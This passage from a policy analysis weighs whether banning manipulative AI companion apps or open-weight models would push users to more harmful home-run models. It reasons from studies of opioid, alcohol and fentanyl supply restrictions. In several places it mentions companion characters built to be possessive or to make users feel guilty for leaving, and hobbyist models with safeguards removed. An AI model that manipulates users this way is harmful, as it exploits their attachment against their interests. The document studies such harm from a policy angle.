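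Even where these conditions hold, the iron law concerns the ratio of strong to weak doses, not the number of strong doses people take, so a ban can still lower total harm. Suppose that people take 100 weak doses and 20 strong ones, and that a weak dose does one unit of harm and a strong dose three. After a ban, they take 40 weak doses and 16 strong ones. The ratio of strong to weak doses rises from one fifth to two fifths, as the iron law predicts, but total harm falls by 45 per cent, from 160 units to 88.

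The effect also depends on how the charge is set. A 100 per cent tax would raise the coffee prices to $6 and $3, leaving the ratio at 2. Nesbit (2018) notes that economists therefore expect a shift towards higher quality only from a fixed tax per unit, not from a percentage tax. If penalties rose in proportion to a drug's price, the push towards stronger drugs would disappear.

### Why a home model is different

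Suppose the coffee shop keeps its prices the same but charges $50 for membership. The good coffee still costs twice as much as the ordinary kind, so members have no new reason to prefer it, although people who drink little coffee will not join. Borcherding and Silberberg overlooked this difference when they argued that tourists in Maine will eat better lobsters than the locals do. A tourist pays for the journey once, however many lobsters she eats. In *Good Grapes and Bad Lobsters*, Cowen and Tabarrok (1995) corrected the condition to require that the cost fall on each unit rather than be a one-time entry fee.

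Setting up a companion at home is a one-time burden, like an entry fee. The user may need a better graphics card, and she has to install a chat program and find a model and a character card. Each further hour of conversation then uses the same electricity whether the character is gentle or possessive. The effect also requires a price difference, but a character card for a jealous partner costs no more than one for a kind partner. Because p₁ equals p₂, the first part of Borcherding and Silberberg's bracketed expression is zero.

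The work of setting up a home model selects for committed users. If set-up takes ten hours and someone then talks to the companion for only ten hours, each hour of conversation has required an hour of work. Over a thousand hours of conversation, the same work comes to 36 seconds an hour. A ban that left only home models would therefore keep out most casual users, and the people who moved to them would mainly be those who expected to talk a great deal. The table shows this pattern, with a tenth of users accounting for 40 per cent of the harm.

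Some inconveniences do recur with every conversation. A phone app opens in a moment, whereas a home user may have to sit down at a particular computer, and a teenager may have to wait until nobody else is in the room. These small inconveniences could favour sessions intense enough to be worth the trouble. The Conversation's *The internet is made of cats and you can blame economists* describes the reverse effect, in which the internet removed the cost of delivering each item and so made trivial items relatively cheaper. But home users can easily avoid the inconvenience, because software can already send a companion's messages to their phones. An illegal hosted service would fit the iron law better, because its operator would risk discovery with every new customer and could charge more for whatever those customers wanted most.

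### Forums of committed users

A defender of the iron law can drop the argument about prices and still expect stronger models, even if each conversation is free. If casual users leave and committed ones remain, the forums where people share character cards and modified models will serve an audience with stronger tastes. Members will recommend the characters that absorbed them most, others will copy those and make them more intense, and a newcomer from a banned app will find nothing milder.

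This objection is serious and probably right in part. A ban would send new members to these forums, and a larger audience gives people more reason to make things for it. But some committed users do not want a more possessive companion. Some run a model at home because they want the same companion next year, or because they want privacy. A home user can also open the character card and delete the line that makes the character sulk, whereas a drug buyer takes whatever strength the dealer has. Hobbyists have also become more productive without a ban. The monthly output of models with their safeguards removed almost quadrupled when better software appeared.

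The objection also combines two changes that affect total harm differently. When casual users leave, the average intensity of the companions still in use rises even if nobody switches to a stronger one, but this adds no harm. Harm rises only if the people who move get a more harmful companion than before or spend longer with it. In the example in the table, the harm to them would have to increase by at least 75 per cent before the ban did more damage than good. A survey that found more intense companions on home computers than in apps could not separate the two changes. Researchers would have to follow the same people from the app to the home computer.

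## Bans that moved users to a more dangerous drug

Applying the break-even rule requires estimates of the share of harm that moves to a new source and of how much worse that source is. The best estimates come from natural experiments, which compare people or places that a real event affected to different degrees. The event researchers have debated longest occurred in August 2010, when the American company Purdue Pharma stopped shipping its original OxyContin painkiller and sold only a version that was hard to crush.

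### The crush-resistant pill

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Each of the original pills held a large dose meant to be released over twelve hours. Users could get the whole dose at once by chewing the pill, or by crushing or dissolving it to snort or inject, which gave a stronger high and a greater risk of overdose. The new pill makes this difficult. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy et al., 2025) describes the Canadian version, which flattens under pressure and turns to gel when wet. Some users got around this with a microwave oven, and the new design doesn't stop people from swallowing several pills whole.

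For people who crushed their pills, losing the original OxyContin pill was much like a ban on the product they wanted, although no law prohibited it and OxyContin remained available on prescription. The effects are easier to interpret than those of most bans because they depended mainly on how users responded. Alpert, Powell and Pacula point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that Purdue was the only legal maker, so no other company could step in with the original pill. The remaining stock soon ran out, and the original pill's share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4 per cent in January 2011 to 0.6 per cent that December.

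### Comparing states

In a national household survey, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. The two trends might have been unrelated, because states were also closing "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely, and setting up databases to catch excessive prescribing.

Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, it should have done so most where misuse had been most common, and earlier misuse ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island. Their basic equation is:

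Heroin deaths per 100,000 in state s and year t = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Mₛ + error

Mₛ is the state's average rate of OxyContin misuse between 2004 and 2009. The term αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, and γₜ accounts for anything that affected all states in a given year, such as a national fall in heroin prices. δₜ is the number of additional heroin deaths, relative to 2009, associated with each percentage point of earlier misuse.

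Before 2010, δₜ was close to zero, meaning that states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had neither more heroin deaths than other states nor a faster rise in them. From 2011 their heroin deaths climbed faster, and the gap widened until the data ended in 2013. For each percentage point of earlier misuse, misuse fell by 0.8 points and heroin deaths rose by about 2.5 per 100,000 people. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives the main estimate of 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of misuse removed.

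The study's best-known estimate is that the new pill may explain as much as 80 per cent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The calculation compares the 101 per cent rise in the heroin death rate with the 21 per cent rise estimated for a state where nobody had misused OxyContin. (The increase is given as threefold in the paper's introduction, which fits the 2014 figures better.) No such state existed, so the 80 per cent is an extrapolation and makes more sense as an upper limit than as a best guess.

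Total overdose deaths did not fall. Deaths from oxycodone and similar drugs seem to have declined, but a rise in deaths from heroin, and possibly from stronger synthetic opioids, offset that decline. The estimates for the total are imprecise, so they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Several checks make the main rival explanations less likely. Leaving out Florida, the centre of the pill-mill trade, barely changed the result. Heroin prices did not fall further in the states with more OxyContin misuse. If a broad crackdown on opioids had been responsible, misuse of painkillers in general should have predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but it did not once the researchers took OxyContin misuse into account.

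### One death for another

A second group of economists, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), reached a similar conclusion mainly from the timing in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They estimated that the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in the month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks turned downwards in that quarter, so a general shock to opioid use is an unlikely cause.

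Evans and colleagues also divided the states into four groups by their oxycodone use and heroin deaths before the switch, using heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and rose most where both figures had been high. Opioid deaths, which had been climbing quickly, levelled off. The combined total did not fall, and they concluded that heroin deaths had replaced opioid deaths one for one.

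That is a statement about deaths, and it could be true even if only some former OxyContin users took up heroin. If heroin were ten times as deadly, ten people switching to it would cancel the benefit of ninety others giving up drugs. Alpert and colleagues had no state figures on heroin use, so they couldn't count the people who switched. But they found that for each percentage point of earlier misuse, admissions to treatment for heroin rose by about 51 per 100,000 in 2012, compared with 1.7 additional deaths. That suggests that many people switched.

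The most direct evidence on individuals comes from Cicero and Ellis's survey of 153 OxyContin users, which Alpert and colleagues report. Of these users, 33 per cent said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 per cent of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed had stopped taking drugs. Under the break-even rule, the new drugs would have to be only 9 per cent more harmful than OxyContin to cancel the gain from the people who stopped (1 + 3/33 = 1.09).

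But the survey is weak evidence. Its sample was small and not random, and it measured shares of people, while the rule requires shares of harm. The rule also assumes that the harm stays the same for people who keep using the drug, but someone who now swallows a pill instead of injecting it may be much safer. And a survey of existing users leaves out everyone who never started. Alpert and colleagues suggest that the new pill might do more good in the long run by deterring new misuse.

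Longer-run evidence so far points the other way. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* summarises a later study in which Powell and Pacula followed overdose deaths to 2017. By then the death rate had grown by 27 per 100,000 in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one per 100,000 in the ten least affected. Powell and Pacula attribute part of this difference to the reformulated pill, which they find increased overall overdose rates where people had previously misused OxyContin. Illegal markets had grown to serve people who switched to heroin, and those people were exposed to fentanyl when it later entered the heroin supply. A study ending in 2013 would have missed most of that harm.

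### Whether heroin was already rising

Some researchers doubt that the new pill started the heroin epidemic. In a review, Wilson Compton of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and two colleagues argued that heroin use was rising before the authorities restricted opioids. According to HealthDay's *Pathway to heroin described in NEJM commentary* (2016), 914,000 Americans reported using heroin in 2014, 145 per cent more than in 2007. Compton and his colleagues also found that few painkiller users switch to heroin. The figure was 3.6 per cent within five years, according to MDedge's *Increased heroin use may not be linked to rise in prescription opioid*.

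Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that this does not explain the abrupt change in 2010. The low rate of switching, 3.6 per cent, is also a weak objection. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.3 million Americans used painkillers non-medically in 2014, and 3.6 per cent of that number is about 155,000 people. Tetrault (2016), in *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids*, notes that the move to heroin seems to be concentrated among people who misuse painkillers often or are already addicted. An average across all users is therefore a poor guide to what the heaviest users will do when their supply changes.

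### The pills that stayed on sale

A stronger challenge came after *The Washington Post* won a court order releasing federal records of pain-pill sales. Earlier researchers knew how much oxycodone each state received, but not who made it. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, used the new records to separate OxyContin from generic oxycodone, which other companies sold and which users could still crush. OxyContin was a smaller part of the market than most people had assumed, making up only 18 per cent of the oxycodone sold by weight in 2006.

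Zhang and Guth compared 379 metropolitan areas and concluded that many users had switched from OxyContin to generics. In areas with a lot of earlier OxyContin misuse, generic sales made up for between 55 and 68 per cent of the fall in OxyContin sales, depending on the method. Heroin deaths rose more in areas with high exposure to generics before 2010, but not in areas with high exposure to OxyContin. When Zhang and Guth left generics out of the analysis, they found the same link between OxyContin and heroin that earlier studies had reported. They argued that those studies had attributed to OxyContin a rise in heroin deaths that was associated with generics.

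This is a good reason to doubt the 80 per cent figure, but it is not conclusive. People misused both drugs in the same places, so their effects are hard to separate. In the year-by-year analysis of heroin deaths, neither drug had a statistically significant effect when both were included. Zhang and Guth also say they cannot rule out that some people moved from OxyContin to heroin. They reject the idea that the new pill was the sole cause of the heroin epidemic, but Alpert and colleagues made a weaker claim than that.

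Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, studied 9,419 opioid deaths in West Virginia between 2005 and 2020. The shift towards illicit drugs fitted better with the third quarter of 2011, when shipments of all oxycodone and hydrocodone pills began to fall, than with the introduction of the new OxyContin a year earlier. The study covers one state with no comparison group, and the researchers say that their design cannot establish cause. If the broader fall in shipments did drive the shift, people still moved to illegal drugs because the legal supply was cut.

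The disagreement is mostly about which drugs people switched to and which restriction caused the switch. If most people switched to generics, which were about as dangerous as the old pill, the new pill achieved little. Heroin was much more dangerous, so if enough people switched to it, the harm to them offset any benefit to others. Neither Zhang and Guth nor the two earlier teams found that the new pill reduced overdose deaths overall.

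### When the substitute is legal

People who lost the old OxyContin could turn to another legal painkiller instead of heroin. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) examines Opana ER, which came in similarly large doses. Its sales roughly doubled in the eighteen months after the reformulation, and by January 2012 the increase equalled about 41 per cent of the fall in OxyContin sales. (This can't simply be added to Zhang and Guth's figure for generics, since one is a national total and the other comes from comparing cities.) Some of the increase was ordinary medical use, but the main practical difference between Opana ER and the new OxyContin was that Opana ER could still be crushed.

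Opana ER replaced the lost OxyContin almost one for one in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but replaced about 3 per cent of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii. Marketing may explain part of the difference. According to lawsuits against Endo, the maker of Opana ER, the company used prescribing data to aim its sales calls at doctors who prescribed a lot of OxyContin.

Then, in February 2012, Endo began shipping a crush-resistant version of Opana ER. By April, supplies of the old version had fallen by 99 per cent. In states where Opana ER had been popular, another wave of users moved to heroin. Graham and colleagues estimate that if users had not moved to Opana ER first, heroin deaths in states with the same earlier OxyContin use would have grown by as much as 33 per cent less between 2009 and 2016. Because the two partial withdrawals came one after the other, users had time to become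 dependent on Opana ER before the old version of it disappeared too.

After Purdue's switch in Canada in 2012, six other companies began selling crushable versions of the drug. The government proposed in 2015 to make tamper resistance compulsory for all legal versions, but abandoned the plan the following year. A private member's bill also failed. Opponents warned that the rule would push people towards illegal drugs. The second wave after Opana ER suggests that they had a point, and that closing the legal route does not help someone who is dependent and can buy heroin. Graham and colleagues would instead steer demand towards the least harmful substitutes, such as methadone and buprenorphine, two opioids that doctors use to treat addiction.

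Restrictions on flavoured e-cigarettes raise the same problem, because cigarettes remain legal and easy to buy. If vaping is 90 per cent less dangerous than smoking, as in the earlier tobacco calculation, someone who goes back to cigarettes takes on ten times the harm. Suppose everyone who gives up flavoured e-cigarettes was equally at risk and now either smokes or stops using nicotine. The restriction then increases total harm if more than one in ten of them smoke. People who switch to unflavoured e-cigarettes don't affect this calculation, and teenagers who never start vaping count in the restriction's favour unless they smoke instead. A large fall in e-cigarette sales is therefore poor evidence of success on its own, since a much smaller rise in cigarette sales could outweigh it.

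### What has to be true for displacement to cancel a ban

OxyContin users had a close substitute available, it could be far more harmful, and many users were too dependent to quit. Without a substitute, a ban cannot move even dependent users to something else. If the substitute is no more harmful than the original, switching makes the ban ineffective but adds no harm. And if users are not very attached to the product, most will give it up rather than look for a dangerous replacement.

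Someone who loses a companion app can switch to a model on a home computer, but this is harder than switching to a different brand of pill at the same pharmacy. Other apps, ordinary chatbots and human company are easier to reach.

The comparison is weaker still when a government withdraws an open-weight model rather than an app. Pharmacies ran out of the old OxyContin within about a year, so its users could not continue as before. People who have already downloaded a manipulative model keep their copies, so the withdrawal neither helps them nor drives them to anything worse. Displacement is therefore a concern mainly for people who were about to download the model and now look for another instead.

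The difference in harm is the condition with the least support. Heroin can stop breathing, and its strength varies from one purchase to the next. Nobody has measured a comparable difference between a companion app and a home model, and the home model may be less harmful for some users. Heroin users were exposed to fentanyl when their suppliers changed what they sold, whereas a home companion gets more manipulative only if someone changes the model, the character card or the software.

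The effect of attachment is harder to judge, because it could either keep users from switching or push them to switch. One opioid relieves the craving for another, which is why dependent users could move from OxyContin to Opana ER to heroin. A person attached to one companion may not want a different one. But if she can write a character card that recreates its name, manner and their shared history, she has a strong reason to spend an evening setting up a model at home, and her attachment will carry over to it.

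## Supply cuts, consumption and potency

Purdue withdrew one product, but its substitutes stayed on sale. Other restrictions have made every version of a drug scarcer at once, so users had fewer alternatives. The evidence from these market-wide cuts is more favourable to prohibition, especially in its early years.

### Alcohol Prohibition

Nobody kept reliable records of how much Americans drank between 1920 and 1933, when making and selling alcohol was a crime. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel inferred it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, which tend to rise and fall with drinking. They estimate that consumption fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 to 70 per cent of that level over the next several years.

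*From Prohibition to Regulation* describes a trade in adulterated and even poisonous alcohol. If bootleg liquor killed more people per glass than legal liquor, estimates based on death rates would overstate how much people drank under Prohibition, and drinking would have fallen by more than estimated.

It is also unclear how much of the fall the law caused. In a Cato Institute paper, Mark Thornton, the economist who developed the iron law, notes that drinking per person had been declining since 1910, reached a record low in the depression of 1921 and began to rise the following year. He cites Clark Warburton's estimate that Americans bought perhaps 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

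Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption barely changed immediately after repeal and returned to its pre-Prohibition level only later. If the law had still been holding drinking down, consumption should have jumped. Perhaps the law was no longer restraining many people by 1933, or perhaps it had changed habits that took years to change back, at a time when the Great Depression had left people with little to spend on drink. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, Miron (1999) argues that Prohibition probably had a small effect on drinking and may even have increased it. He finds some support for the idea that Prohibition didn't raise prices much, since illegal sellers avoid taxes and regulations.

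The health evidence is a little more favourable to Prohibition. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) used death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, to separate the effects of state bans, earlier federal restrictions and the national ban. It found that state bans had very little effect, while the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20 per cent. This modest benefit probably reached some heavy drinkers, the group least likely to quit.

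The iron law predicts a shift from beer to spirits, but Thornton's evidence for this shift is a comparison of spending, which can mislead. If the price of spirits quadruples and people drink half as much of them, spending on spirits still doubles.

### The fentanyl shortage

Deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold over fifteen years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, Science, 2026) suggests that a major disruption to the illegal trade caused much of this fall.

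Petrova (2026) reports in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by American authorities fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per cent at the end of 2024. Dealers who run short often dilute what they have instead of raising the price. The number of seizures also fell, by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although politicians were still pressing for enforcement. Caulkins and Reuter, in *What’s behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, add that counterfeit pills contained less fentanyl.

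Drug users noticed a shortage too. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* reports that the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads on a Reddit forum about fentanyl between January 2020 and June 2023, or about one in 760. Over the following sixteen months it appeared in 143 of 3,993, or about one in 28. The later figure may be too low, because moderators of such forums banned posts about shortages for a time, according to Petrova.

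Opioid deaths in Canada began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, at about the same time as in the United States. Trouble at the Mexican border or between Mexican cartels should have had little effect on Canada, because Canadian producers make their own fentanyl, whereas Americans get most of theirs from Mexico. But both supply chains rely on precursors, the chemicals from which producers make fentanyl, and many of these come from China. After Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to cooperate more on drug enforcement, the Chinese authorities removed online advertisements for precursors, closed some marketplaces and warned chemical companies about illegal sales.

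The exact cause of the shortage is less certain than the shortage itself. Deaths began falling months before the two presidents met, so the measures that followed their meeting may have prolonged the decline but cannot have started it.

### How much of the fall the shortage explains

Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity is not the same as lower supply, since dealers might sell as many bags as before with less fentanyl in each. A weaker dose is less likely to kill the buyer whatever the reason for it, but the reason matters a good deal for policy. If dealers were diluting fentanyl with sedatives for reasons unrelated to scarcity, Chinese precursor controls would deserve no credit.

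A more damaging criticism came in September 2026 from Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, including Rosalie Pacula, who had also worked on the OxyContin studies. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* compared the national purity figures with deaths in each region. If purity was driving deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate while purity doubled (July 2022 to September 2023) | Change while purity fell by more than half (October 2023 to September 2024) |
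|---|---:|---:|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Only the West fits in both periods. Dasgupta and colleagues then tested price inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which could plausibly cause an overdose. Before any adjustment for trends over time, both were more closely correlated with overdose deaths than purity was in the original paper. Many things rose and fell together after the pandemic, so the correlation between purity and deaths is weak evidence on its own.

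The purity figures may also be misleading, because in 2023 and 2024 the Drug Enforcement Administration concentrated on large seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy. Part of the rise and fall in purity may therefore reflect which samples it tested. This is only limited evidence against the supply explanation, since bad purity data can hide a real connection as easily as create a false one, and the two periods contain only 15 and 12 months. In British Columbia, where researchers used samples from local drug-checking services, each additional percentage point of fentanyl was associated with 0.072 more drug deaths per 100,000 people, although the relationship varied greatly between districts.

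*Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that deaths had peaked in 45 states before mid-2023, but slowed most sharply in 2024 in every region. A shortage that began in mid-2023 could not have started the decline in those states, but it could have made the decline much steeper.

Several other explanations remain. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* notes that the estimated number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and that a model published in 2022 had predicted a peak in 2023. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal argue, according to a Cato Institute article, that deaths rose abnormally during the pandemic and then returned towards their long-term trend, partly because many of the people at highest risk had already died. The Canadian comparison doesn't rule this out, since Canada had the pandemic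 too. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, considered five possible causes and concluded that two changes in supply may both have contributed.

### How long the relief lasted

Vangelov and colleagues warned against assuming that the reductions would last long. The national improvement has lasted longer than many people expected. Jennings (2026) reports in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that deaths fell by another 12 per cent in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties.

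*Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) reports results from urine tests of people in treatment for drug problems. In the western states, fentanyl concentrations fell by 59.3 per cent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4 per cent over the next two years, to about 50 per cent above their starting level (0.407 × 3.684 = 1.50). Over the same years, powder, which is usually stronger, largely replaced counterfeit pills at the scenes of fentanyl deaths in the West. In the other three regions, concentrations were still well below their early 2023 level in September 2026. People in treatment are not typical of all users, but the reversal in the West is large enough to treat as a warning.

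Earlier precursor controls had shorter effects. Filter quotes Vangelov and colleagues as saying that American restrictions on methamphetamine precursors in the 2000s reduced availability and harm "for at least some months". Methamphetamine then became more available and more potent than it had been before the restrictions. Producers can often switch to another chemical route or buy precursors from another country. The Government of Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada* reports that fentanyl makers there have been using a wider range of precursors, probably in part to get around controls.

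### Australia's heroin shortage

The longest-lasting benefit followed a shortage of heroin itself, which suddenly became hard to find across Australia in January 2001. *Examining the Long-Term Effects of the 2001 Australian Heroin Shortage* (Moore and Schnepel, 2017) reports that the price of a pure gram rose by more than 700 per cent in less than six months. Opioid deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed near that level for the next three years, according to *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006).

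Many users switched drugs, injecting more cocaine in New South Wales and more amphetamines and benzodiazepines (a type of sedative) in Victoria. Some also took greater risks when injecting. But Degenhardt and colleagues found no increase in deaths from these other drugs in the early years, and only a small rise in stimulant deaths later. In terms of the break-even rule, the substitutes were much less deadly than heroin, whereas OxyContin users had switched to a deadlier drug.

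*Opioid Use, Health and Crime* (Moore and Schnepel, 2021) followed people identified as opioid users from records of drug offences. At first, other drug use and more crime, including homicides, offset the gains from fewer overdoses, so someone who judged the shortage after a year could reasonably have called it a failure. Most of these harms faded over the eight years of the study, while the reduction in deaths persisted, saving about one person in 48.

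Degenhardt and colleagues think police work probably contributed to Australia's heroin shortage, along with changes in the countries that produced the drug. A few highly centralised networks were importing heroin in bulk. The authorities arrested key organisers and in 2000 seized the equivalent of 30 per cent of a year's consumption, compared with about 10 per cent in earlier studies that had found routine seizures ineffective. Australia is also an island with a small heroin market, and its users had good access to treatment and clean needles. Few other countries could expect the same result. Even in Australia, regular users could eventually find heroin again, although *Using intervention time series analyses* reports that it remained more expensive and weaker than in the 1990s.

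### Testing the iron law

The drug got weaker in both shortages, the opposite of what the iron law predicts. The law is about what smugglers choose to carry when every shipment is risky, but a dealer who can't get enough of a drug can dilute it to make his stock last. Tighter enforcement can therefore make a drug stronger or weaker.

The iron law fits the evidence better when one drug replaces another. Fentanyl is up to fifty times as potent as heroin, and it spread as governments were restricting prescription opioids. Fischer, Pang and Jones (2020) argue in *The opioid mortality epidemic in North America* that producers were filling the gap left by those restrictions. They point out that Quebec, where doctors had prescribed far fewer opioids than in other provinces, avoided the dramatic rise in deaths. But they admit that Washington and Oregon don't fit this explanation. Both had high prescribing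 rates and are close to British Columbia, one of the worst-affected places, yet deaths from synthetic opioids had barely risen in either state.

A rival explanation is that producers found a cheaper way to make an opioid. Wang and Lassi (2022), in *Combating illicit fentanyl*, observe that a few competent chemists can make a batch of fentanyl in several days in a small laboratory. Opium poppies need three months, a lot of land and armed guards. The two explanations overlap, since a legal crop would not need armed guards. However, heroin had been illegal for decades before fentanyl replaced it, so the ban alone cannot explain the timing of the change. Something else must have changed, such as the supply of chemicals or the knowledge of how to use them.

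Another difficulty for the iron law is that many people who took fentanyl had not chosen it, whereas buyers in the coffee example choose the better coffee because it has become relatively cheap. Fischer and colleagues note that dealers sold fentanyl in counterfeit pills or mixed it into heroin and cocaine, where buyers could not easily detect it. Traffickers benefited from the smaller volume, and customers' taste for a stronger drug may have had little to do with the switch to fentanyl.

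Governments then banned fentanyl as a class, including variants that nobody had yet made. China did so in 2019. Wang and Lassi report that American authorities seized 314 shipments of fentanyl sent directly from China in 2018 and only 12 in 2019. Yet American overdose deaths rose by 28.5 per cent to a record 100,306 in the year to April 2021. Chinese companies had turned to selling precursors, and some production had moved to India. The ban worked against one route but did not reduce the total supply enough to lower deaths.

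Nitazenes came next. Chemists first made these synthetic opioids in the 1950s, but they were never brought into medical use. Pereira, Quintas and Neng (2025), in *Nitazenes*, consider their spread consistent with the iron law. A few grams can make thousands of doses, the ingredients are not legally controlled, and a slight change to the molecule can take it outside the law's scope.

The order of events gives this account only limited support, because it can rule out some causes but can't show what would have happened without a ban. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (Scully, Castle and colleagues, 2026) dates the first nitazene in a toxicology case to March 2019, in Canada. China's class-wide ban took effect that May, so it could have caused this first appearance only if chemists were preparing for it. The American class-wide ban, from February 2018, came early enough to be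 a cause.

The quick, specific response that followed is better evidence. The first nitazene to spread widely was isotonitazene. The United States banned it in August 2020, its use fell sharply, and by November a close relative, metonitazene, was poisoning people. But the replacement was weaker: Pereira and colleagues put isotonitazene at about 500 times the potency of morphine and metonitazene at about 100 times. Some later nitazenes were much stronger than either, which suggests that producers were looking for drugs the law had not yet covered, at any strength that would sell.

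Nitazenes have not replaced fentanyl so far. Scully and colleagues found them in 23 of the about 33,000 deaths that the coroner's service examined in the Australian state of Victoria between 2021 and 2025. The number could still grow, and most laboratories' routine tests miss these drugs.

### Whether anything could serve as a precursor for companion models

Precursor controls work because each batch of fentanyl uses up chemicals, so producers have to make less once deliveries stop and their stocks run down. A conversation with a locally run AI companion uses electricity but leaves the copied weights intact.

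The closest equivalent to Australia's heroin imports is the supply of new base models, the large general-purpose models that hobbyists adapt. Training one is so expensive that few organisations do it, which makes them easier to regulate than thousands of hobbyists, much as Australia's few heroin importers were easier to disrupt than street dealers. If these developers stopped publishing weights, home companions would improve more slowly, but existing ones would keep working. Some home users might return to hosted services as those continued to improve, which would reduce total harm only if the hosted companions were less harmful. The restriction would do little to reduce manipulation itself, because existing models can already make users feel guilty for leaving.

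Graphics chips are more like a drug laboratory than the chemicals used in it, because a card can run companions for years. Restricting sales would therefore raise the entry cost for newcomers but not affect existing users. It would also burden people who want a card for games or video editing, just as controls on precursors affect companies that use the same chemicals for legal products. Restricting the specialised chips that developers use for training could delay new base models, but would have the same limits as stopping their release.

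The iron law of prohibition applies only when someone gains from packing more strength into less volume, as fentanyl traffickers do. People who share character cards for free do not gain from this, and a possessive character takes up no less space than a gentle one. Hobbyists do compress models to fit on home computers, but compression tends to make a model slightly less capable and does not make it particularly likely to plead with users.

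The experience with nitazenes is easier to apply, because it depends on how easily a producer can vary a banned product. If a website removed one possessive character by name, an author would soon post another with a new name and a few altered sentences, which would take minutes to write. A rule against any character card with instructions to make users feel guilty about leaving would be harder to avoid by rewording. But an author who wanted to keep people talking could switch to flattery, which the rule would not cover.

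## Trials and cohort studies of harm-reduction services

Harm-reduction services are mainly for people who keep using a drug despite controls on supply. Researchers have tested a few of these services more rigorously than any ban, because clinics can randomly assign patients to treatments, which governments can hardly do with a prohibition. Most of the evidence on the other services comes from cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without deciding who receives the service.

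The table ranks the main services by the strength of the evidence that they reduce harm, strongest first. A service near the bottom may still work well. The middle column gives the feature each service relies on, which would also have to exist in any other field for the service to be copied there.

| Service | What it relies on | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone and buprenorphine | A safer substitute that satisfies the craving | Randomised trials, and cohorts of several hundred thousand people |
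| Supervised heroin prescribing | The same drug in a known dose, with staff watching | Randomised trials in a small, selected group |
| Needle and syringe programmes | A replaceable object that carries the infection | Cohort studies, with results that vary by region |
| Take-home naloxone | A sudden event that a bystander can see and reverse | Observational studies, and natural experiments that disagree |
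| Supervised consumption sites | A place where users meet staff | Comparisons of neighbourhoods before and after opening |
| Prescribed safer supply | A substitute of known strength that the patient takes herself | A matched cohort and a provincial comparison that point different ways |
| Drug checking | A contaminant that a laboratory can measure | Individual cases of detection |

### Methadone and buprenorphine

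Both medicines act slowly and last a long time, so a patient on a steady dose avoids withdrawal and has less reason to buy heroin. Buprenorphine activates opioid receptors only partly but binds to them strongly. *Reframing Buprenorphine as a Pharmacologic Modifier of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* argues that buprenorphine may therefore make an otherwise fatal dose of fentanyl survivable.

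*Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality* (Santo, Clark and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 randomised trials with 36 cohort studies of almost 750,000 people. In the cohort studies, the death rate during treatment was 0.47 times the rate outside it. An earlier review, *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017), found 11.3 deaths a year per 1,000 people on methadone and 36.1 per 1,000 among people who had left it. Deaths from overdose were 2.6 and 12.7 per 1,000, respectively.

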